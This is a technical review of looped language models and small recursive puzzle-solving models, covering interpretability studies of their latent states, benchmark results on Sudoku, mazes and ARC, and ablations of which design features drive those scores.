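Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, looked for such cycles in four models. They ran each for 128 loops on 256 GSM8K problems and measured how far the state after each layer was from its value in the last loop. Huginn, Parcae and a retrofitted Llama settled quickly into separate fixed points for each layer. Ouro, which receives the question only once, kept drifting. In untrained networks, every design was unstable when the loop did not receive the input again.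 Receiving it again made most designs stable, but not with Ouro's way of normalising the state.

Without a system prompt, exceptions such as states that circle without settling made up only about 0.02% of tokens in Huginn. This figure depends on thresholds the researchers chose by eye. *Solve the Loop* (2026) builds on the finding with a model that refines its state until it hardly changes, instead of running a set number of loops.

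In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting state matters by adding random noise to it at the last token of the prompt, before the first loop. Huginn, Parcae and a retrofitted OLMo all receive the input on every loop. In these models, noise fifty times the size of the state often changed the wording of answers but left the shares of broken, fluent and refused answers unchanged. In Ouro, noise four times the size of the state produced broken text or fluent text about something else, because it destroyed the model's only copy of the prompt at that position.

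In some looped models, the starting state still affects the result after several loops. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) found that in a model with four passes, noise did the most damage when it was added early. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) reports that of five configurations, only Huginn had learned a contraction, an update that brings different states closer together. Running half the usual loops raised Huginn's loss by only 0.0018, so its later loops contribute little when it predicts ordinary text.

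### The same work on a changing state

The layers of an ordinary language model specialise. Early layers tend to mix information across the text, middle layers hold the representations most useful for other tasks, and late layers sharpen the prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues found that looped models usually repeat these stages within each loop rather than spreading them across loops. One loop of Ouro resembles a whole Llama model. The retrofitted models repeat the middle stages, while their opening and closing layers handle the first and last. Huginn's pattern of mixing matches no known ordinary model, which the researchers attribute to Huginn normalising its state at every layer.

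Olszowiec and colleagues found the same constancy in the attention heads of the block's last layer, which kept their roles from loop to loop in all eight models they tested. If the tenth loop achieves something the first did not, that is mostly because it starts from a different state.

Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, measured how the state moves. They trained a 12-layer model of GPT-2's size with three separate loops, around layer 4, layers 5 and 6, and layer 7. Within each loop, the steps shrank rapidly over the first 5 to 10 repetitions. Later in training, consecutive steps pointed 50 to 60 degrees apart, so the state followed a curve. The jumps from one looped block to the next were much larger. The researchers describe the loops as making small refinements, but acknowledge that their evidence is observational and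 comes from one small model.

### Reading the answer after every loop

Huginn was trained with a random number of loops, so its closing layers learned to read the state after any loop. A researcher can therefore pass the state after each loop to the closing layers and see what the model would have answered at that point.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) did this for 30 loops on 260 multiple-choice questions, running each one 25 times with its four options in random order. One question was what starfish are, given that they aren't fish. Huginn first spread its probability roughly evenly over the options, then favoured "fish", and finally switched to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye describe the general pattern as exploration, tentative commitment, and then either convergence or backtracking.

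They count exploration as over when the probabilities have almost stopped changing for three loops in a row, using a threshold of 0.01 for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between one loop's distribution and the next, which is zero when the two are identical. To make the task easier, they kept each question and its right answer but replaced the wrong options with obviously unrelated ones. The abstract says this shortened exploration by 54%, but according to the body of the paper, the original questions took 54% more loops than the easy ones, so exploration became about 35% shorter. When they removed the right answer, the probabilities stayed spread out through all 30 loops.

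Backtracking means that one option leads for at least three loops, another later leads for at least three, and the second is the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases with the original options. The abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time.

The paper reports that accuracy was 34% higher in cases with backtracking than in cases without it. Because these are different cases, the figure doesn't show how much the model gained by changing its answer. Measuring that would require comparing its accuracy just before and just after the switch. The paper also doesn't specify whether the 34% is relative or in percentage points, but it is probably relative. The model ended on the right answer in 52% of its reversals, so a 34-point gap would put accuracy in the other cases at 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while a relative difference would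 put it at about 39%.

Huginn may also be unusual in how late its predictions settle. Olszowiec and colleagues recorded the loop after which the most likely token no longer changed. In Ouro, Parcae and the retrofitted OLMo, the first loop settled 76% to 89% of the tokens in the models' answers. In Huginn, the first loop settled 33%, and it took 8 to 11 of the model's 16 loops to settle 90%. The timing hardly changed in any model on harder problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. On arithmetic, Huginn changed its top token more often as the numbers grew from one digit to three. These averages cover every token of a written answer, most of which are easy to predict, so they could hide extra computation on a few difficult ones.

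Another weakness of the exploration measure is that probabilities can keep changing long after the top answer is settled. In Ouro, Parcae and the retrofitted OLMo, 73% to 88% of the total change came after that point. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, explain how the top answer can stay the same through such changes. The scores of all the options may rise together, the top option may extend its lead, or another option may gain on it without catching up. They also stress that an early answer can match the final one and still be wrong.

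### Looking for intermediate results

A model that reasons in steps should also produce intermediate results that are not among the possible answers. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for these in Huginn, using 2,000 small sums such as (9 + 8) × 2. When made to answer immediately, with 16 loops, the model got 19% right. For the main test, they kept 67 correctly answered questions whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the 6 should become prominent in the readout before the 7.

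The intermediate and final results both rose quickly among the model's likely tokens during the first loops, with the final result ranked higher. Around the sixth loop, the intermediate result overtook the final one in most examples, which might mean that the model was re-evaluating the answer. Lu and colleagues left that question open.

The results also depended on how they read the state. After the block's fourth layer, translating the state directly into vocabulary gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while passing it through the closing layers gave digits. After the first layer, direct translation gave digits and the closing layers gave words. Cui and Ye used the closing layers to read the state after the fourth layer, which gives digits, so this problem doesn't undermine their readings.

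Extra loops did little to replace written steps. On GSM8K without written reasoning, accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, compared with 24.9% with written steps under the same strict scoring. Lu and colleagues found limited evidence of a readable chain of thought in Huginn, but they don't rule out a hidden one. Small sums are also a weak test, since a model may answer them from a memorised table, as Merin suspected of Qwen.

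The evidence of intermediate results is better for Ouro. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, translated its states into words with a method that estimates how each state affects later ones. When the prompt mentioned the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the first loop's states translated to words such as "footwear", and the second's to "Italy", which the prompt never mentions. In a separate experiment, they replaced an intermediate concept in the state with another, and in 38% of 192 trials the answer changed to the one the new concept implied. Replacing it only in the second of the four loops lowered this to 21%, partly because later loops recomputed the original concept from the context.

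So Ouro computes intermediate results and uses them, at least on some questions. The same edit succeeded in only 13% of trials on Huginn, but Huginn answered fewer than half of the unedited questions correctly.

### Search or a better estimate

An internal search has to compare candidates and discard some of them. The switch from "fish" to "echinoderm" looks like that, but it could also happen if each option's score were simply approaching its own fixed point at its own speed. Suppose both scores start at 0. The score for "fish" follows 0.5*x* + 1 and settles at 2, while the score for "echinoderm" follows 0.9*x* + 0.4 and settles at 4, but slowly:

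| Loop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fish" | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.97 | 1.98 |
| "Echinoderm" | 0.40 | 0.76 | 1.08 | 1.38 | 1.64 | 1.87 | 2.09 |

"Fish" leads for six loops and "echinoderm" from then on, which meets Cui and Ye's definition of backtracking, although neither score ever depends on the other. The other findings are also consistent with independent scores. Plausible wrong options have final scores closer to the right one's, so they take longer to separate, and when there is no right answer, none gains a clear lead. A model may well judge by association quickly and take longer to work out the exact category. In a different looped model, *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) found that later passes mainly redistribute probability among tokens that already ranked high after the first, which also looks more like refinement than backtracking.

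Wang and Reid's interventions on Huginn limit the kind of search the model could be doing. Partway through the loops, they changed one word of the prompt that the block receives on every loop. The answer switched to fit the new prompt in all 30 tests, even when the change came as late as loop 12 of 16, and the old answer faded within about two loops. When they instead cut off the prompt from loop 8, the answer's median rank among possible tokens fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop. Huginn therefore seems to recompute its conclusions continually, with a memory of about two loops. If it were searching, it would have to work out repeatedly which candidates it had rejected. However, the tests used only a few short prompts and no questions on which the model reverses itself.

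A more direct test would check whether rejecting an answer affects later loops. In one run, the researcher lets "fish" become Huginn's leading answer and then lose the lead. In another, the researcher suppresses "fish" in the state during the early loops, so that it never leads. At the same late loop, the researcher pushes both states equally far towards "fish" and counts the loops until "echinoderm" leads again. If the model searches by trying candidates one after another, the first run should recover sooner because it has already rejected "fish". If the state is only approaching a fixed point, both runs should take about equally long. A search that compares all the options afresh in every loop would also give equal times, so only a difference would be strong evidence on whether the model searches. None of these studies ran such a test.

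## Small recursive models for Sudoku, mazes and ARC puzzles

Huginn and Ouro were trained on ordinary text, most of which is easy to predict without extra loops. Another group of looped models is trained only on puzzles, which seem to need long calculations. These *recursive models* have a few million parameters and are trained from random weights, without any written reasoning steps. The two best known are the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence presented in June 2025, and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published that October.

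### Four sets of puzzles

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put together two of the four benchmarks in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. *Sudoku-Extreme* consists of 9 by 9 Sudokus, many of which enthusiasts regard as exceptionally hard. The researchers measured difficulty by how many guesses a fast solver program had to take back, which averaged 22 per puzzle, compared with 0.45 for a recent set of handmade puzzles. Models train on 1,000 puzzles, each with 1,000 variants made by changes that keep the rules intact, such as swapping all the 3s and 7s. The test has 422,786 other puzzles, and an answer counts only if all 81 cells are right.

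*Maze-Hard* has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes on a 30 by 30 grid, all with a shortest route of more than 110 steps. The model must mark a shortest route on the grid. Wang and colleagues describe any shortest route as correct, but later papers compare the output with one reference route, cell by cell. Most of the mazes have several shortest routes, according to *Reasoning on the Simplex*, so exact matching can mark a correct route as wrong. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a different set of mazes for this reason.

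The other two benchmarks come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation such as filling in every enclosed area. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It gets two attempts at each grid, and its score is the share of test grids it gets right. ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, has 400 public training tasks and 400 public evaluation tasks. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has 1,000 public training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks. Its tasks combine several transformations, and people find them challenging but can solve them.

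HRM and TRM train on the training tasks, on 160 tasks from a related collection, and on the example pairs of the evaluation tasks, but not on the test answers. Rotating, recolouring and shifting the grids gives up to 1,000 variants of each task.

### How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model works

HRM fills in the whole grid at once, whereas a language model writes its answer one token at a time. Each cell is a token, and every token can attend to every other.

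HRM has two modules, each a Transformer with four layers. The fast module updates a state *z*, and the slow module updates a state *y*, from which an output layer reads the answer. If *x* stands for the processed puzzle, the updates are

*z* ← Fast(*x* + *y* + *z*),

*y* ← Slow(*y* + *z*).

In each cycle, the fast module runs twice and the slow one runs once. Two cycles make six runs of four layers each, or 24 layers, which the researchers call a *segment*.

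The two speeds should keep the loops from settling too early. Once a looped network reaches a fixed point, further loops change nothing. In the earlier rule 0.5*x* + 1, changing the 1 to a 3 moves the fixed point. A slow module that makes such changes gives the loops a new fixed point to move toward. Wang and colleagues compare the slow module to planning and the fast one to detailed calculation, by analogy with brain regions that work at different speeds.

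Like Huginn, HRM saves memory in training by computing gradients through only part of its loops, in this case the last run of each module. Wang and colleagues justify this by assuming that the states have reached a fixed point. The same toy rule shows what the shortcut leaves out. The fixed point of 0.5*x* + *b* is 2*b*, so raising *b* by 0.1 raises the fixed point by 0.2. A calculation through all the loops arrives at this factor of 2 by adding up the influence of *b* on each loop, starting from the last:

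1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

HRM keeps only the first term, so it would estimate an increase of 0.1, which has the right sign but is half the true size. With 0.9 in place of 0.5, the true factor would be 10, but HRM's estimate would still be 1. In a network with many dimensions, the shortened gradient can also point in a different direction from the full one. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) argues that the assumption itself is doubtful because HRM applies it after only four runs. Even in a longer example that Wang and colleagues plotted, the slow state was still changing at every step.

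The model has up to 16 segments to solve each puzzle. After each segment, training compares the predicted grid with the solution and updates the weights. The next segment continues from the *y* and *z* that the last one produced. Gradients don't pass back to earlier segments, so memory use stays constant. The model learns to improve whatever state it starts from, including a half-finished Sudoku.

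Running all 16 segments on an easy puzzle would waste training time, so HRM also learns when to stop. A small output layer estimates the value of stopping, which is high if the current answer is correct, and the value of running another segment. When stopping has the higher estimated value, training usually moves on to a new puzzle. On Sudoku-Extreme, training used fewer than two segments per puzzle on average, so the model saw many more puzzles in the same time. Learning the value of continuing requires a second run through the model, which roughly doubles the computation per update. At test time, HRM always runs all 16 segments, or 384 layers.

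### How the Tiny Recursive Model simplifies it

Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the analogy with the brain. In TRM, *y* is the current answer and *z* is a latent state that holds the reasoning behind it, much like a chain of thought. On a Sudoku, the output layer turned *y* into the filled grid but did not produce a solution from *z*.

One network with two layers does the work of both modules. It can tell its two jobs apart because the puzzle *x* is part of the input only when it updates *z*. In pseudocode, training on one puzzle looks like this:

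```
repeat up to 16 times:              # supervision steps
    repeat 3 times:                 # recursions
        repeat 6 times:
            z = net(x + y + z)      # improve the reasoning
        y = net(y + z)              # improve the answer
    read the grid from y, compare it with the solution
    update the weights, using gradients from the last recursion only
    stop if the model predicts that its grid is correct
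```

Each recursion runs the two-layer network seven times. A supervision step has three recursions, so it runs the network 21 times, for a total of 42 layers. Sixteen steps run 672 layers per puzzle, and *Random Recursive Models* (2026) gives the same count. By comparison, Huginn runs 132 layers per token at 32 loops.

TRM backpropagates through all seven runs of the network in the last recursion, so it doesn't need to assume a fixed point. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's tests on Sudoku-Extreme, this raised accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4%. The first two recursions only bring the states closer to a solution. TRM's stopping rule is also simpler than HRM's, because the model predicts whether its current answer is right and doesn't need the second run that HRM uses to estimate the value of another segment.

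For Sudoku, Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced TRM's attention with a layer that learns one fixed set of weights between cells, which cut the model from 7 million to 5 million parameters and raised accuracy from 74.7% to 87.4%. This makes sense because the same cells constrain each other in every Sudoku puzzle. In a maze, which cells constrain each other depends on the walls, and the version without attention solved no mazes.

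Both models have enough layers to run flood fill, a simple algorithm, on these mazes. If each layer performs one round, a route longer than 110 steps needs more than 110 layers. TRM would reach that depth during its third supervision step and HRM during its fifth segment.

### What they score

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC benchmarks, also tests some models itself. Its paper *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports HRM's results on a *semi-private* set, whose tasks are not available online. ARC Prize later replicated TRM's results as well.

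| | HRM, reported by its authors | HRM, ARC Prize | TRM, reported by its author | TRM, ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55.0% | – | 87.4% | – |
| Maze-Hard | 74.5% | – | 85.3% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 32% | 44.6% | 40% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0% | 2% | 7.8% | 6.2% |

All four ARC Prize figures are lower than the reported ones. ARC Prize considers HRM's drop on ARC-AGI-1 to be on the high side of normal variation, since that benchmark's public and semi-private sets aren't matched in difficulty. A model that had overfitted the public tasks might have fallen to 10% or less. The two ARC-AGI-2 sets are matched in difficulty, and ARC Prize doesn't regard a score of 2% as meaningful progress.

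Scores this low are also noisy. The ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set has 120 tasks, so each is worth about 0.8 points, and the difference between 7.8% and 6.2% is about two tasks. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) ran a released TRM model under their own procedure, and it scored 4.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Their retrained version of TRM with attention reached 73.6% on Sudoku, close to the original 74.7%. The Sudoku result is therefore much better established than the ARC-AGI-2 result.

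Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary eight-layer Transformer of HRM's size on the same data. It scored 21.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and zero on the other three benchmarks. Eight layers are too few for flood fill at one round per layer, but they would be enough for path doubling, which covers 128 steps in seven rounds. Too little data may partly explain the low scores. On the full Sudoku collection, with 3.8 million training puzzles, the ordinary Transformer reached 16.9%, while HRM scored close to 100%. In earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite, a 175-million-parameter Transformer trained on a million mazes still solved fewer than 20% of 30 by 30 mazes, with 64 attempts at each.

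Wang and colleagues also read out HRM's answer after each update of its states. On mazes, the model seemed to mark several possible routes at once and then remove the blocked or longer ones. On Sudokus, it filled in digits, ran into contradictions and changed earlier cells, which they compare to depth-first search with backtracking. This looks more like internal search than anything in Huginn, because a wrong digit makes other cells wrong too. But a network that revises all its cells at every step would also change its answers often. They call the analysis preliminary and don't claim to know which algorithm the network runs.

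### Against large general models

When TRM came out, it beat several well-known language models on ARC puzzles with a tiny fraction of their parameters. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, about 100,000 times as many as TRM, scored 15.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.3% on ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0% and 4.9%. But xAI's Grok 4 scored higher than TRM, with 66.7% and 16.0%, according to Jolicoeur-Martineau's own table.

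*Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) points out a flaw in the comparison. The small models' scores come from the public evaluation sets, while the large models' scores come from the semi-private ones. If ARC Prize's score of 32% for HRM replaces the published 40.3%, HRM falls behind OpenAI's o3-mini, at 34.5%. TRM, at 40%, is still ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Large models have since moved far ahead on ARC. By December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per task (ARC Prize, 2025). A system that Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at about $30 per task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists 92.5% for an April 2026 system from Noemon that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to propose, check and refine rules. Noemon reported this score itself, on public tasks, so it is weaker evidence than a result on semi-private tasks. ARC Prize had already noticed Gemini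 3 using the correct ARC colour codes when the prompt didn't mention them, which suggests that its training data contained ARC tasks.

Running costs differ less between these systems than their sizes suggest. ARC Prize put TRM at $2.10 per ARC-AGI-2 task, almost the same as Opus 4.5, and the leaderboard lists Noemon's system at $4, presumably also per task. HRM's price of $1.68 per task includes training the model from random weights, whereas the large models' prices exclude training, which accounts for almost all of their extra cost. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the Sudoku model in under 36 hours on one graphics processor and the ARC models in about three days on four.

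A recursive model handles only the kind of puzzle it trained on, while large models can do many other things. HRM can't even take a new ARC task without further training, because it identifies each task by a code learned in training. Small and large models can work together, though. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 ARC Prize contest, combined a language model with parts based on TRM. Its system scored 24% on the contest's private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.20 per task.

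In published comparisons on Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard, the small models still outperform large general models. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the puzzles they were given. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) tested two open Qwen models of about 30 billion parameters. Neither solved any Sudoku, and the better one solved 0.2% of the mazes. None of these tests included the leading models of 2026. A general model that can run code could also use an ordinary solver, so these results are more useful for studying internal reasoning than for choosing a Sudoku program.

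### The strongest small models of 2026

Several groups have improved on TRM, often by changing how each loop's result enters the state. In TRM, the new output simply replaces the old state. The newer models mix the two:

new state = old state + γ · (output − old state),

where γ lies between 0 and 1, and TRM corresponds to γ = 1. In InfiLoop, the model of Li and colleagues, γ depends on a learned score for each output, so the network can largely ignore a bad one. Shakhvalieva and colleagues first limit how far the state may move and then apply a learned γ at each position.

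Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, give each number in the state its own fixed γ, from 1 for the fastest down to 1/49 for the slowest. The answer comes only from the slower half of these numbers. This let them merge *y* and *z* into one state and replace TRM's nested loops with one loop. The simpler model beat their well-tuned TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku and matched it on mazes. It scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

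In *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) achieved the best ARC scores for a model trained from scratch. They wrote programs that generate and check new examples for every ARC-AGI-2 training task, so their model had far more varied data than TRM.

| | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 5 million (Sudoku), 7 million | 87.4% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
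| InfiLoop, Li and colleagues | 7 million | 97.9% | 87.4% | 49.1% | 13.6% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues | 13.6 million | 98.4% | 84.7% | 59.5% | 11.7% |
| *Reasoning on the Simplex* | – | 95.1% | 92.0% | – | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | – | – | – | 84% | 46.7% |

The researchers reported these figures themselves, the ARC scores come from public tasks, and the models ran for different numbers of loops. Scores can be lower on hidden tasks than on public ones. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), a version of TRM scored 10% on the public ARC-AGI-2 set and, after a short round of further training within the contest's computing limits, 6.67% on semi-private tasks.

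Sudoku scores have gone even higher under easier conditions. Glass and colleagues report 98.75% for a model that chose among many parallel attempts. *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (2026) reports 99.9%, but describes a training set of 3.83 million puzzles instead of 1,000.

Comparisons between the models depend heavily on how well each group trained its baselines. Shakhvalieva and colleagues state that they retrained HRM and TRM in their own code, and their TRM scored 80.0% on mazes and 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2, well below the published results. But their TRM scores for Sudoku and ARC-AGI-1 match the published ones to the decimal, so it is hard to tell which baselines they retrained.

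The most informative test of the new model is an arithmetic puzzle, separate from the four benchmarks. The model receives three to eight numbers and a result, and has to fill in the missing operators (plus, minus, times or divide). In training, the results ran from 0 to 101. On new expressions with results in that range, an ordinary Transformer found the operators in 78.5% of cases, TRM in 98.8% and the new model in 96.3%. When the results ran from 102 to 201, the scores were 7.5%, 36.2% and 71.2%. TRM's loss of almost two-thirds of its accuracy suggests that it relied partly on shortcuts. The new model's procedure was more general, though not fully so. Part of the difference came from which updates the gradients ran back through in training. A version of the new model with gradients through the same number of updates, placed differently, scored 99.6% inside the training range and 17.9% outside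 it.

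## Where the small models' puzzle scores come from

Several features of HRM and TRM could each account for their scores, including the loops, the two separate states and, on ARC, the many variants of each task and the vote that chooses the answer. Several groups have removed or replaced these features one at a time to see which matter.

### Two modules do no better than one

In August 2025, ARC Prize replaced HRM's fast and slow modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size, 27 million parameters, and kept the rest of the procedure. With untuned settings, the Transformer came within about 5 points of HRM on ARC-AGI-1. The two scored about the same when trained with one segment. HRM did better with more segments, but its lead shrank at the highest counts. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of its lead.

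The same seems to be true of Sudoku. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained an eight-layer Transformer that updates a single state 16 times. Its best saved version solved 51.4% of 500 test Sudokus, slightly more than HRM. But they picked that version by its score on these same puzzles, and the next one they saved solved only 32.6%, so the comparison shows at most that the two models are roughly equal.

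Shakhvalieva and colleagues tested whether the fast and slow updates should share weights or have separate ones, keeping the total number of parameters the same. Separate weights were slightly better on Sudoku, shared weights were better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, and there was almost no difference on arithmetic puzzles. TRM had already merged the two modules, and these results give no general reason to separate them again.

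### Models that run only once

The replacement Transformers in these tests still ran in a loop, so measuring what the loop contributes requires a control that runs its layers only once. Rodrigues and Kang trained one with eight layers and about as many parameters as HRM, on the same Sudoku data. It filled in about 61% of the cells correctly but never solved more than 0.4% of the puzzles.

Shakhvalieva and colleagues tested a single-pass control on more tasks. One is the Game of Life, a simulation in which each cell of a grid lives or dies at every step depending on its neighbours. The model receives a starting grid and a number of steps and must produce the resulting grid.

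| | Single pass, 8 layers | HRM | TRM | Shakhvalieva and colleagues' looped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 18.3% | 50.0% | 87.4% | 98.4% |
| Maze-Hard | 8.0% | 71.1% | 80.0% | 84.7% |
| Game of Life | 8.2% | 5.0% | 7.1% | 66.1% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 33.5% | 40.3% | 44.6% | 59.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1.7% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 11.7% |

On Sudoku and mazes, the looped models solve several times as many puzzles as the control. On ARC-AGI-1, the control is only 7 points behind HRM and 11 behind TRM. It is 26 points behind the new looped model, but that model also differs from the control in other ways, such as the noise added in training and an extra layer that mixes neighbouring cells. The table doesn't show how much of the 26 points comes from looping. The gap also depends on how well the control was trained, since Wang and colleagues' own single-pass control scored only 21.0% on ARC-AGI-1.

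Looping isn't enough either. HRM and TRM did no better than the control on the Game of Life, even though each step depends on the one before, which should suit a looped model.

None of these controls uses as much computation as the looped models. Shakhvalieva and colleagues calculate that a full run of 16 segments uses 48 times as much computation as the control for HRM, and 84 times as much for TRM. The results show that one pass through eight layers is too little for hard Sudokus and long mazes, but not that repeating layers works better than an ordinary network with hundreds of different layers.

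### ARC tasks: a rule learned during training

Loops help HRM on ARC, but mostly during training. When ARC Prize raised the maximum number of training segments from one to two, the score on ARC-AGI-1 rose by 13 points, and with a maximum of eight it was twice as high as with one. A model trained with up to 16 segments but run for only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Running it for more segments at answer time added much less. Training with more segments may help because the model then learns from many half-finished grids as well as from blank starts.

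Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found similar results for TRM in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*. They tested the version that ARC Prize had used to check TRM's scores, reading out the answer after each of its four recursion steps. Accuracy was 38.25% after the first step and 40.5% after the fourth, and continuing to six steps didn't change it. They conclude that the model behaves almost like a single-pass system on these tasks. However, the four steps may be the four updates of *z* that this version makes before each update of *y*, and the paper doesn't make clear whether TRM's outer loops kept running during the test. If they did, the first-step figure already reflects a long computation. ARC Prize's experiment is easier to interpret because it directly reduced the number of segments.

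The models can answer this quickly because they do not work out an ARC task's rule at test time. A person looks at the example pairs, infers the transformation and applies it to the new grid. HRM instead trains on each example pair as a separate item, labelled with a code for the task and its variant. At test time, it receives only the test grid and the code, so any information about the rule must already be in its weights, including the vector learned for that code. ARC Prize describes this as gradient descent writing a program for each task into the network.

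To test how much HRM learns from other tasks, ARC Prize trained it only on the example pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks, leaving out the 560 other tasks. The score fell from 41% to 31%, so HRM kept about three-quarters of it without them. The evaluation tasks could still help one another, and training a separate model for each task would prevent this. ARC Prize didn't run that stricter test but guesses that the result would be close to the 21% scored by an earlier system from Liao and Gu, which learns each task from scratch.

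Roye-Azar and colleagues tested how much TRM depends on the codes. It scored 40% with the correct codes and zero with random codes or with one blank code for every task. They suggest that the code works like a key that retrieves a stored program, which the small looped network then runs, though they didn't examine the internal states. The zero scores are understandable because the code is the model's only source of information about which task to do. If a grid has some enclosed areas, for example, the task could be to fill them, count them or mirror the picture. The zero scores also don't show that the model had memorised the test answers, which it never saw in training.

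Voting contributes a large share of TRM's score. For each test grid, the standard procedure makes 1,000 rotated and recoloured variants, runs TRM on each, converts the answers back and picks the most common one. Roye-Azar and colleagues measured 40.00% with the vote and 29.25% with a single run on the original grid. The vote is practical because a TRM run takes about 32 milliseconds, so a thousand take half a minute. The eight-billion-parameter Llama model that they trained for comparison took over four seconds per answer, so a thousand would take more than an hour. For HRM, ARC Prize found that using fewer variants in the vote lowered the score only slightly, especially if the model had trained on many variants. This is compatible with the TRM result, because reducing the number of variants is a milder change than removing the vote. HRM also didn't need all the variants in training. With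 300 per task instead of 1,000 it scored nearly as well, and with 30 it came within 4%.

On ARC, then, the evidence favours a learned mapping over an internal search. Most of the computation goes into finding a rule that fits the examples, which happens in training, and the network applies the rule quickly afterwards. This is an unusual case of amortization, because the model learns each rule to use it on only one or two test grids. If anything here counts as search, it is the use of gradient descent to find a rule that fits the examples, followed by a vote among a thousand answers, and both happen outside the network's own loops.

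### Sudoku: settling on a wrong grid

A model can't solve Sudoku by storing a separate rule for each puzzle, because the rules are always the same and every grid is new. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, examined how HRM gets from the clues to a solution.

Ren and Liu first tested the assumption behind HRM's shortened gradient, that the state stops changing once the model has found the answer. The assumption held on the hard puzzles of Sudoku-Extreme. But when they gave HRM almost finished Sudokus, with a single row or even a single cell left blank, the model kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. On some grids with one missing digit, it was wrong after every segment.

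A procedure that applied the rules of Sudoku would solve these grids most easily. HRM had trained only on very hard puzzles, and its errors track unfamiliarity rather than difficulty, which is evidence that it uses a heuristic. Ren and Liu added to the training data a copy of each puzzle with a random share of its blanks filled in. This eliminated the failures on easy grids and raised accuracy on the hard test puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

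They then followed the error on each puzzle from segment to segment. Averaged over all puzzles, the error falls smoothly, as if every segment improved the grid a little. On a single puzzle, it usually falls quickly at first and then stays level for many segments. After that, it either drops to zero almost at once or never reaches zero.

During the level stretch, the state often stays close to one point. For one puzzle, Ren and Liu found that point and the point of the correct solution, then started the network from many places around them. The state moved to whichever point was closer. HRM solved the puzzle in one or two segments when it started near the correct point, but stayed trapped for a long time or permanently when it started near the wrong one. Both points are *attractors*, fixed points that draw in the states around them. HRM starts every puzzle from the same state and settles on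 the first attractor it reaches, whether or not the grid there is correct.

Ren and Liu explain why the model can get stuck on a wrong grid by counting rule violations. The count adds up the surplus copies of each digit in every row, column and box, so a legal grid scores zero. Suppose a finished grid is correct except that a 3 and a 7 in the same row and box are swapped. The row and the box still contain every digit once, but one column now has two 7s and another has two 3s, so the count is 2. Correcting only the first cell repairs its column but puts two 3s in the row and in the box, and the second column still has two 3s. The count therefore rises to 3 before the second correction brings it to zero. A process that changes one cell at a time and accepts only improvements would stay at 2.

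In the puzzle they plotted, this count had a shallow local minimum at the wrong attractor, rose slightly on the way to the right one, and then fell to zero. They call it premature to say that HRM actually minimises such a quantity.

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* concludes that HRM is guessing, and its fixes give the model more guesses. One fix was to run HRM on nine versions of the same puzzle, each with different digits swapped. Another was to run ten checkpoints from different points in training. In both cases, the answer was chosen by a vote among the runs that the model had stopped as finished.

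| HRM on Sudoku-Extreme | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Original model, one run | 55.0% |
| Vote of ten saved versions | 64.2% |
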